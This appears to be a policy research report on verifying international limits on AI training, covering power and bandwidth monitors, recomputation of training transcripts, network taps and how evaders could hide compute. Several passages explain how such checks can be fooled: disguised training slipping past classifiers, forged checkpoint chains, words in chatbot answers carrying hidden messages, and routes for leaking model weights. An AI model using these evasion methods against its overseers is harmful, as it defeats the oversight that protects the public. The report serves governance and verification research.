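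Power is much less useful for measuring how much computation a chip has done. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format and even on the particular numbers being multiplied. If an inspector knows only that a declared job should take between 80 and 120 joules, a company that does it with 80 can use up to 40 on something else, and the meter reading will still be within the expected range.

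*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how large this gap could be on A100 GPUs. In the worst case, a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format.) The paper's measurements showed that a company could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. With the strictest additional checks, which include rerunning the declared work, the worst-case figure falls to about 0.06.

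### Limiting traffic between machines

A government could also limit the traffic between machines that training needs. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype with four A100 GPUs in two machines. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, while a language model answering questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second, which is about 100 times what answering questions used and a thousandth of what training used.

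If a bandwidth limit only triggers an alarm, someone still has to decide what caused it. A hard cap slows training whether or not anyone recognises the activity as training. At 1 megabyte a second, a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than 15 days.

Some training methods need much less communication because the machines work separately for long periods before combining their results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one of these on a model with 8 billion weights. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which were easy to detect. Under a hard cap, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The original run, at around 2 gigabytes a second, would have moved its 10 terabytes in under an hour and a half. Training a small model under the cap would therefore be slow but might still be worthwhile,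 and better methods could reduce the traffic further.

The cap can also interfere with inference. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, so a busier service could easily exceed the limit. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeds it, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their software version "trivially spoofable" because the company being checked would control the machines that measure and report the traffic. They also warn that the limit may not constrain reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, which has far fewer gradients to exchange. The limit also doesn't restrict training within a single group of machines. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, a group of 72 chips would take four days to reach the draft treaty's first threshold, 10²² FLOP, and over a year to reach 10²⁴.

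### Ten training jobs among 10,000

Hidden training would presumably be rare, so false alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 jobs, 10 of which are secretly training models, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier checks each job once. The classifier detects 98.9% of training jobs, so it would probably flag all 10. It would also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 9,990, or about 306 jobs. Only about one alarm in 32 would be correct, compared with 97% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, where more than half of the runs were training.

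Whether 306 false alarms are too many depends on how inspectors respond to them. Inspectors could probably ask for the records of all 316 flagged jobs, or rerun a small part of each one to check what it does, but they couldn't reasonably shut down 316 customers. A real monitor would also check each job repeatedly. With a reading every 30 seconds, a 3.06% error rate would produce about 88 false alarms a day for every chip that wasn't training.

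### Do repeated readings help?

Inspectors could wrongly flag fewer harmless jobs by waiting for several alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, like coin tosses, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000. Inspectors would then expect fewer than one of the 9,990 harmless jobs to be flagged three times, and they would still catch nearly all 10 training jobs.

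But the errors may come from the job itself. If 306 harmless jobs look like training, they will still look like training however many readings the monitor takes. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that this is at least partly true. Their classifier was right 98.15% of the time with five seconds of readings, and between 98.2% and 99.0% of the time with 15 seconds to two minutes. If most of its mistakes had been due to chance, the extra readings should have removed more of them.

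Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found a more extreme case when he tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version trained to resist disguises mistook every recording of a model reading prompts for training, so repeating the measurement wouldn't have helped. The version trained only on ordinary work made that mistake on only 2.4% of those recordings, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector couldn't have told from either classifier which mistake to expect.

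Monitors can also keep missing the same training run. In the simulations of whole data centres, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, and up to 13% of the disguised runs escaped detection for a whole day, presumably because some runs were consistently harder to detect than others. If the errors were independent, a data centre with hidden training would set off about 78 alarms over the day's 288 observations, compared with about three for one without it, and the two would be easy to tell apart.

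Persistent misses are worse than persistent false alarms because nobody investigates a miss. When a job causes false alarms, inspectors can investigate it once and recognise it next time, though a cheat would then want to imitate that job.

Adding a different kind of measurement would probably help more than repeating the same one. When Rahman and Tajdari connected one of their computers to a power meter, it showed four of the disguises using 180 to 230 watts outside the GPU, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. The GPU's own counters couldn't detect this extra power use.

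### Comparing the chip with its declared work

Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by checking whether a chip is doing its declared work, rather than trying to recognise training. In Kimpson's alternative, the operator declares what the chip will do, inspectors record the current it draws while it does those things, and any other pattern sets off an alarm. Inspectors then don't need a definition of AI or examples of every way to disguise training.

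Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. His monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test, he hid 188 periods of training, some as short as five seconds, within normal service. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

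The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The chip generated answers for less than half an hour, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour in a busy service.

The monitor flags anything undeclared, so its alarm was on 99.8% of the time when Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI programs. A chatbot company could perhaps declare all its work in advance, but a university whose researchers run new simulations every day would find this hard, as it would using chips that run only approved programs. The recordings also go out of date. When Kimpson used recordings from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of normal answer-writing from other days.

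After a false alarm, inspectors at least know that something is wrong. But if a company secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording its declared work, the monitor may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and later test the monitor on training they know about. This test isn't foolproof, because a monitor that detects obvious training can still miss the kind that most resembles the declared work.

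### What nobody has tested

Rahman and Tajdari ran these experiments on at most eight GPUs in one machine, far fewer than a production cluster has, and trained models of up to 70 billion weights. They expect larger training runs to be distinctive because the machines have to communicate so much, which is plausible. They also tested only Nvidia chips, whereas Google and Amazon use their own designs as well.

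Scientific computing is another gap in the studies, which include simple programs, such as simulations of particles that attract one another, but not a national weather forecast. Weather models often divide the map among many machines, which must exchange values along the borders at every step. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would probably cripple such a model, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test one. A forecaster who works backwards from the latest observations to correct the starting state might also set off a monitor designed to detect backward passes. If the forecaster is training a neural weather model, the alarm would be correct, but the law might allow the training.

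A chip in a real data centre may also serve thousands of users, process data and run short experiments on the same day. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one workload at a time, and their examples of inference involved only reading text, not writing it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that companies use much of their computing power for experiments, which may resemble neither a large training run nor a normal chatbot service.

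The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that their physical signatures could converge. Reinforcement learning already combines the two. A company could use 90 machines to generate attempts at problems and ten to update the weights. A monitor would correctly label the 90 machines as inference, but inspectors would still have to find out whether the answers were going to customers or to the other ten machines.

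## Can a developer prove what it computed?

Inspectors could ask the company to declare what its chips computed and then check the declaration, instead of guessing from the chips' power use. The company (the prover) would keep a record of each job, and the inspectors (the verifier) would rerun parts of the jobs to check that the results match, a method called recomputation. But the record contains the company's most valuable secrets, and a company that has broken the rules will try to falsify it.

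### Committing to a record

A cryptographic commitment lets a company commit to a record now and reveal it later. The company computes a file's fingerprint with a hash function and gives the verifier only the fingerprint. When the company shows the file, the verifier recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches. The company can't substitute another file, because nobody knows how to find a second file with the same fingerprint. The verifier also can't reconstruct the file from the fingerprint.

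The verifier can still sometimes guess what was hashed. If a company commits to one word of a chatbot's answer, the verifier can hash every word in the vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that an attacker with one chip as fast as a bitcoin-mining chip could identify passages of up to about seven tokens in a month. A company can prevent this by committing to longer passages, or by adding a long secret random number to each file before hashing it.

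A commitment shows that the company hasn't changed its record since making it. It doesn't show that the record was true to begin with.

### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a company's record against what its chips did. Firmware, the software built into each AI chip, would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory. It would store a hash of this snapshot for inspectors to find, and the company would keep the copy. The timing must be random, or the company could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days.

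The company also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in the order the program used it, and complete copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the company has to produce a transcript of training that results in the hashed weights. Inspectors can then see from the transcript how many operations and what data the run used, and they can test the resulting model.

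A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a piece of it. But even a piece with a million weights, each rounded to a single bit, has 2^1,000,000 possible values. Shavit therefore finds it plausible that a company would struggle to invent a second training run that produced the same piece, though he doesn't prove this.

The verifier needs to repeat only parts of the run. It picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, it trains from the earlier checkpoint on the data listed for that segment and checks that this produces the later one.

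### How many checks are enough?

Suppose 1% of the segments in a transcript are false. A random check misses them with probability 0.99, so 300 independent checks all miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. That chance is the same whether the transcript has 10,000 segments or a million. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

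Random checks work badly against a company that needs only one false segment. It could join the first half of one real training run to the second half of another, and every segment except the one at the join would be genuine. In a transcript of 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of finding the false one. Baker and colleagues recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

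Inspectors also have to check a sample of the chips, because a company could hide snapshots or tamper with the firmware. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its log and look for physical damage. Suppose the law limits training to 10²⁵ FLOP. Snapshots from before that point don't prove a violation, since the company could have stopped there, so Shavit calculates the odds of catching a run that reaches twice the limit. Running at top speed, about 3,900 H100s would need 30 days to do the second 10²⁵ operations. If the company owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has about a 3.9% chance of having taken part, and 95% of the participants would have taken at least one snapshot that month. Each inspection has about a 3.7% chance of finding such a snapshot, and 62 inspections a month would have a 90% chance of catching the run.

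Shavit estimates that an agency would need about 232 inspectors to watch ten million faster chips around the world for runs of this size. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would have to examine 24,300 of the company's 100,000 chips every year, compared with fewer than 800 for the larger run.

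### When the rerun doesn't match

Recomputation would be simplest if a rerun always gave exactly the same weights, because the verifier could then just compare hashes. But unless the developer takes special care, rounding differences make two runs drift apart. Hashes are useless for near misses, since changing one bit of a file changes the whole fingerprint. The company therefore has to reveal the checkpoint itself, and the verifier accepts it if

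‖W_declared − W_rerun‖ < ε

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is the tolerance.

A forger can exploit the tolerance. Hengrui Jia and colleagues used this kind of test in proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing that someone trained a model rather than stole it. Suppose a thief has the finished weights but no training history. The thief picks random starting weights, at a distance of 10 from the finished ones, and draws a straight line between the two. If the tolerance ε is 0.01, the thief can list 2,000 checkpoints along the line, each 0.005 from the last, and declare a step size so small that training hardly moves the weights. A verifier who reruns any segment ends up almost where the segment started, about 0.005 from the next declared checkpoint. That is within the tolerance, so all 2,000 false segments pass. Congyu Fang and colleagues demonstrated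 forgeries of this kind in 2023.

More sampling doesn't help here, because the 95% figure depends on a rerun always detecting a false segment. If reruns detected only half of them, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need 600 to reach 95%. If reruns detected none, no number of checks would be enough.

Shavit says his scheme must withstand a stronger opponent than the thief, because the company has the true transcript and might spend more on a forgery than on the training run. He suggests making the company commit to its data and settings at the start, before it knows which weights the chips will record. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

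Other tests check for signs of real learning. A model tends to remember the examples it saw most recently, so a verifier can check whether each checkpoint does. The points on the thief's line would probably fail, since most of them haven't learned anything. The verifier can also require random starting weights and a random data order, which prevents a company from arranging its data to steer the weights towards a chosen result. In reinforcement learning, however, the model generates its data during training, so the company can't commit to the data or shuffle it in advance. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. They also describe a different trick, in which "training" code reads the finished weights from numbers hidden in the data.

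Exact repeatability would remove the need for a tolerance. DeepSeek already uses deterministic kernels for training, and in 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh got identical results from different types of Nvidia GPU. They calculated with more precision than they needed, rounded the results and recorded which way to round the borderline cases. Their largest model had 117 million weights, so their test was much smaller than a commercial training run. A verifier who doesn't trust the company's type of chip could try to imitate that chip on another type, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation.

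### Checking a chatbot's answers

Inference is easier to check because each answer is a separate, short job. The verifier reruns a sample of prompts with the same random seeds, which leaves little doubt about which tokens an honest company would have produced. When Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested this in 2025, they could tell almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a provider had substituted a cheaper version of a model with its weights rounded to four bits.

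A company might also answer customers with the right model but hide a message in its choice of words. According to Cankaya and colleagues, work by Roy Rinberg and others suggests that rerunning the prompts cuts the hidden information to about 0.1 bits per token, less than 0.5% of what a company could hide without checks. The false-alarm rate in that test was one in 10,000.

A data centre with 200,000 GPUs might produce 400 million tokens a second. If each token leaked 0.1 bits, the company could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the data centre is fully busy and the company controls every answer. If inference were exactly repeatable, the verifier could reject every answer that differed at all, and the leak would shrink towards zero.

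The overhead of these checks depends mainly on how much work the verifier reruns and how much data the company has to store. Shavit thinks companies would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

### Proofs without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof would let the verifier check a computation without rerunning it or seeing the company's data. The company commits to its weights, translates each step of the calculation into equations, and produces a short proof that the equations hold for the committed weights. The verifier can check the proof quickly without learning anything else about the weights. Unlike a sampled transcript, the proof covers every step, and forging one is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound.

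These proofs take a long time to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved the inference of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. ZKPyTorch, from 2025, took about 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take about 42 hours to prove, while a GPU can generate one in well under a minute.

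Proofs of training are further behind. A 2024 system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the classifier is thousands of times smaller than a modern language model. In 2023, Shavit rejected cryptographic proofs of large-scale training as impractical, and these results give little reason to disagree. Cryptographic proofs may be useful sooner for small, important calculations, such as a safety filter's decision.

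### What else did the chips do?

Even a perfect proof that a company did its declared work doesn't prove that it did nothing else. A company with 10,000 chips could use 9,000 to serve customers, prove that it computed every answer as declared, and secretly train a model on the other 1,000. This is the completeness problem, and it applies equally to zero-knowledge proofs and transcripts.

One response is to account for all the chips' time. The 18-day training run on 10,000 H100s described earlier would leave 12 days of a 30-day month to explain. But the company could say its software reached only 25% of the chips' top speed instead of 40%, in which case the same job would fill nearly the whole month. An inspector can't easily disprove this because efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software, according to Baker and colleagues.

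One proposal is to assume that every company runs its jobs efficiently and require it to explain any leftover chip time. This would raise false alarms about honest companies with slow software, so the verifier might have to lend them engineers. A dishonest company could still overstate its work by declaring the same job twice, or by submitting code with extra calculations that its chips never did. Inspectors can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but extra calculations in the code are harder to spot.

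Small gaps in the account matter because data centres are large. If a company with 100,000 H100s accounts for 95% of their time, the chips could still do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year in the other 5%, running at 40% of top speed. That is 60 times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

Inspectors could also limit the memory available for secret work by filling part of it with random numbers, as in Monfared and colleagues' timed test. For example, a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. If the declared model takes up 400 and the inspectors fill another 200, only 40 are left for anything else. Random numbers are the best filler because nobody can compress them.

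Ordinary computing also complicates the accounts. Shavit would exempt some chips from taking snapshots, because chips can't easily distinguish training from other work. The company's proof would then cover only the remaining chips. Baker and colleagues would instead let scientists save the state of a simulation at intervals. Inspectors would rerun some of the segments, as they would for training. They could then check the work without defining AI, but every scientist who used the chips would have to keep a transcript.

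### Watching the cables

A secret model is much less useful if it can't leave the data centre, so Cankaya and colleagues would put network taps, which copy passing data, on every cable to the outside. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves and send the verifier only the hashes, while the company stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the company has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared models generate the recorded answers from the recorded prompts.

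For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, a year's data would take up at most about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

The design's main advantage is that the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical cable, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The company can see that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can see whether the company has altered them. A processor shared by both sides would be hard to trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 Oxford survey that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable opponent hasn't sabotaged a chip during design or manufacture.

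A company could also hide messages in the technical labels on each packet of data, for instance by using one port number for "yes" and another for "no". The device overwrites these labels with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them bit by bit. The result is random if either side chose its number at random. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule so the company can't use the gaps between them as a code.

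Nobody has built the whole device yet. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. The group estimates that, in the worst case, the data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Speed may not be the main obstacle, because existing equipment does similar jobs at 100 gigabits a second or more. The group expects a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

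Some information would still get out. The most serious leak is through the company's choice of words in chatbot answers. A company could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in where the answers break off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly 125 characters. That is too slow to smuggle out a model, but a page of text would take less than a month, and a page might be enough to describe a better training algorithm. The taps also can't detect a hidden radio or an extra cable, so inspectors would have to watch the building as well.

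Taps inside the data centre would reveal more about the computation. But the links between chips carry terabytes a second, and Baker and colleagues say that tapping them would mean redesigning or modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the machine. The links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but at 100 gigabytes a second they would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Inspectors would so have to record random samples, and nobody has worked out how to confirm from these samples that the machines ran only the declared program.

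### Six layers of verification

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Each layer, if complete, should be able to verify an agreement by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all six.

| Layer | What it does | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Some features are common, but probably not secure enough against a state |
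| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between machines | Simpler versions could be added to existing data centres; the strongest need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help account for chip time, and recomputation checks the declared jobs | Could be added to existing chips, but the methods are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Could start soon |
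| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal secret projects | Already exists |

The on-chip layer would give inspectors the clearest view, but some hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid that expense because the verifier can design them separately for security, though it might need millions of them.

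The layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to an office run by the verifier, where they could check the company's declarations in private. Because everyone would go, the company couldn't tell who had reported something. A state could respond by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, and this will get easier as AI does more of the work.

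*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that many agreements could be verifiable without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. One of its ideas is a "digital perimeter", which commits to all the traffic of a cluster of machines. The network taps described above build on this idea.

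### Keeping trade secrets

Every form of recomputation needs somewhere to rerun secret work. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of computers with no connection to the outside world, and so do Baker and colleagues. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, so it can trust the results. The company controls the room around them and everything that leaves it, and might let out only a "yes" or "no" for each test.

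Such a short answer protects the company but gives inspectors little information for investigating anything odd. Human auditors could follow up with new tests, but they would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues consider physically isolating auditors who volunteer. AI auditors could be more convenient, because the company could insist on wiping their memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues think this may become feasible, but the verifier would need to be sure that the AI auditors were competent and that nobody had tampered with them.

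## How likely is evasion, and at what scale?

The checks described so far mostly apply to machines that inspectors know about, so an evader would prefer to train a model on other machines. Nobody has good statistics on how often people would break a rule against AI development, because hardly any such rules exist. But the cost of evasion gives some idea of who could manage it and how large a model they could train.

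### Five kinds of evader

A hobbyist might break a rule out of curiosity or annoyance. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion weights on gaming cards. The team said the run cost $6,500. At the H100 rental price used earlier, $6,500 would buy about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the draft treaty's lowest threshold. Many hobbyists would probably ignore a ban, but this matters little as long as dangerous models need far more computation.

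A start-up needs investors and customers, who would notice if its product was illegal. It can still train a large model if someone lends it the chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open model for which a foundation linked to Nvidia's chief executive is donating computing power. The model uses 23 billion weights for each of 18 trillion tokens, so the training run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty would forbid this run.

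A cloud customer rents chips, perhaps under several names. A frontier company already has enough chips, but regulators know where it is, so it would probably argue that its project was legal rather than hide it. A state can build secret sites, take chips apart and order its employees to keep quiet.

| Evader | Rules that would probably bind | Rules that probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Chips that run only approved programs | Compute thresholds and audits |
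| Start-up | A ban on selling the model | Satellite searches for large sites |
| Cloud customer | Identity checks, with usage added up across providers | Registration of chip owners |
| Frontier company | Compute thresholds and embedded auditors | Vague definitions, or monitoring software it controls |
| State | Chip tracking and inspections with the other side's instruments | Domestic law and rewards for informants |

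Requiring deterministic software would hardly hinder any of them.

### Chips outside the scheme

Governments would have to find the world's AI chips before they could monitor them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Locating the chips is a separate problem, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Krueger is more hopeful, estimating that governments could account for 99.9% of chips, which would leave about 20,000 unaccounted for. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI relied largely on public information.

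The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is more than the roughly 100,000 chips that Fithian thinks were used to train GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has shown that the smuggled chips ended up in one place.

Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. In one test, an automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can look much like a supermarket or hospital from outside, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

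The table shows how long hidden H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take to train a model. The last column is for a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. GPT-6 Astra probably took at least as much compute.

| Hidden chips | Chance of finding the site from outside | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Frontier run |
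|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 10 months | 8 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 29 days | 10 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | High, unless the owner conceals it well | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Very high, but not certain | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months |

*How to Catch a GPU* warns that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. One possible location is the seabed, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that housing 100,000 H100s there is feasible only under demanding conditions. Other countries would most likely detect the site during construction or maintenance if their satellites were watching the shipyards and cable-laying ships.

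*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and many small sites may be able to work together. This should work well for new chips, but it can't recover chips that disappeared before tracking began.

### Splitting a run between cloud companies

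A developer could split a training run among several cloud accounts so that each job stayed below a compute threshold, much as people sometimes split large cash transactions into small ones to avoid reporting them.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could detect developers who split a training run into smaller jobs to avoid a compute threshold. Cloud companies already record how much computing power a job uses and how much data it exchanges. If they also verified their customers' identities and reported large jobs, a regulator could add up the computation in successive jobs and in simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. To enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴. A developer would then have to split a 10²⁶ run into more than 100 jobs to keep each one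 below the flagging level. Disguising the jobs wouldn't reduce the totals, because fake activity can only add to the real work.

The argument about rented chips is persuasive, but Seferis and Fist didn't test it on real cloud records. It depends on a few large providers sharing information, possibly across rival countries, and on regulators recognising when several accounts belong to the same person. It also fails if the parts of a run hardly need to communicate.

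Seferis and Fist count it as a success if the evader needs three years or more, since the frontier will have moved on by then. But under a pause, the frontier would stay roughly where it was. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that at today's rate of progress, training one model for longer than about four and a half months makes no sense, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. If the draft treaty slowed progress as much as Rahman assumes, the limit would rise to about two years. A patient evader would therefore be a bigger problem under a treaty than under today's reporting laws.

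### Training over the internet

An evader could also own many small sites and connect them over the internet. This requires methods like the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, in which separate copies of a model combine their results only occasionally.

The largest run of this kind with published compute figures appears to be Covenant-72B, which participants in the cryptocurrency network Bittensor completed in March 2026. The model has about 72 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Rahman, roughly a thousandth of a frontier run. GPT-6 Astra's chips could have done that much computation in about three and a half hours, even if they were no faster than H100s. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) compares the model's score on a general knowledge test with that of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

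*ImportAI 449* counts about 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, while BlockEden.xyz counts more than 70 participants, perhaps because people came and went. Eight B200s have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, so even these participants would have had to register their machines under the draft treaty.

0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, says it trained a model with 107 billion weights eight months earlier. But it bases its claim to the record on the number of weights, which doesn't show how much training the model received. Bittensor's developers planned to train a model with a trillion weights, but they don't seem to have published a result.

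A thousandfold gap in computing power remains a fairly major objection to decentralised training, although *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, a 2026 opinion article in Fair Observer, claims that every major objection has been overcome.

Rahman uses a simulator to estimate the hardware cost of exceeding compute thresholds within two years while keeping every site below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. The estimates are $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The 10²⁵ figure is about three times the cost of using one data centre. A frontier company or a state could afford any of these, and a well-funded start-up could afford the first two.

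Small sites also limit the size of the model, which wastes some of the computation. After adjusting for this, Rahman's run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one place. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for moderate amounts of extra training, but if it is correct, $3.8 billion would buy the equivalent of about 4% of the frontier run in the table. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that decentralised training could match current frontier models. The simulator also relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, while its largest runs use thousands of sites.

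Decentralised training methods are improving, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep scaling. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that decentralised training will lose little efficiency, so inspectors would have to check small data centres too. Even so, they think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, but not today.

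Monitoring internet traffic probably won't help much. Rahman expects evaders to need less bandwidth than many households have, and encryption hides what they send. A better option is to require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if it calculates more slowly than they do. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of training an illegal model with 10²⁵ FLOP by about half and require around five times as many sites for the same quality.

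### Moving abroad

A company could avoid a national ban by training in another country. Code and weights are easy to move, but 100,000 chips need around 100 megawatts of power and a country willing to host them. If the countries that make the chips joined a treaty and refused to export to non-members, a company that moved would have to use chips that were already abroad. Moving is therefore a much better way to avoid one country's law than to avoid a treaty that includes the United States, China and the main chip-making countries.

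The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they trained them. This gives a company that wants European customers a reason to comply, but it gives no such reason to a government that wants a model for its own use.

### Does the need for scale make evasion too difficult?

Supporters of compute limits can accept that small violations will go unnoticed. They argue that only frontier training is dangerous enough to justify a ban, and that it needs so many chips for months that governments can find them. The estimates above mostly support this argument for a model trained from scratch today. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need 40 years to match a current frontier run.

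The argument gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a training run started three years from now on those 1,000 chips could match today's frontier run in about 18 months. Newer chips would shorten the run further.

Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem, because most of its computation is inference and the machines doing it need to exchange little data. Rahman considers it easier to spread over many sites than the first stage of training, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* lists it among the kinds of training that can be decentralised.

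In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a model with 100 billion weights made 64 million attempts, which took about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP including the updates. A hundred H100s could do this in about seven weeks if they ran at 40% of top speed, which is optimistic for generating text. The evader would need a good model to start with, but developers have already published the weights of many. The need for scale therefore offers much less protection against improving an existing model than against building a new one.

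### Encryption and Volkswagen

Governments have tried to control software before. In the early 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. American companies sold foreigners weaker software with 40-bit keys, each of which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days with about 120 computers. The US government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000.

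A government can't keep a short, useful program inside its borders once people have copies, so a ban on sharing a better training algorithm would probably fail too. But anyone with a home computer could use PGP, whereas someone with a copy of OpenAI's training code would still need the chips to train a model. A trained model's weights are more like PGP, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

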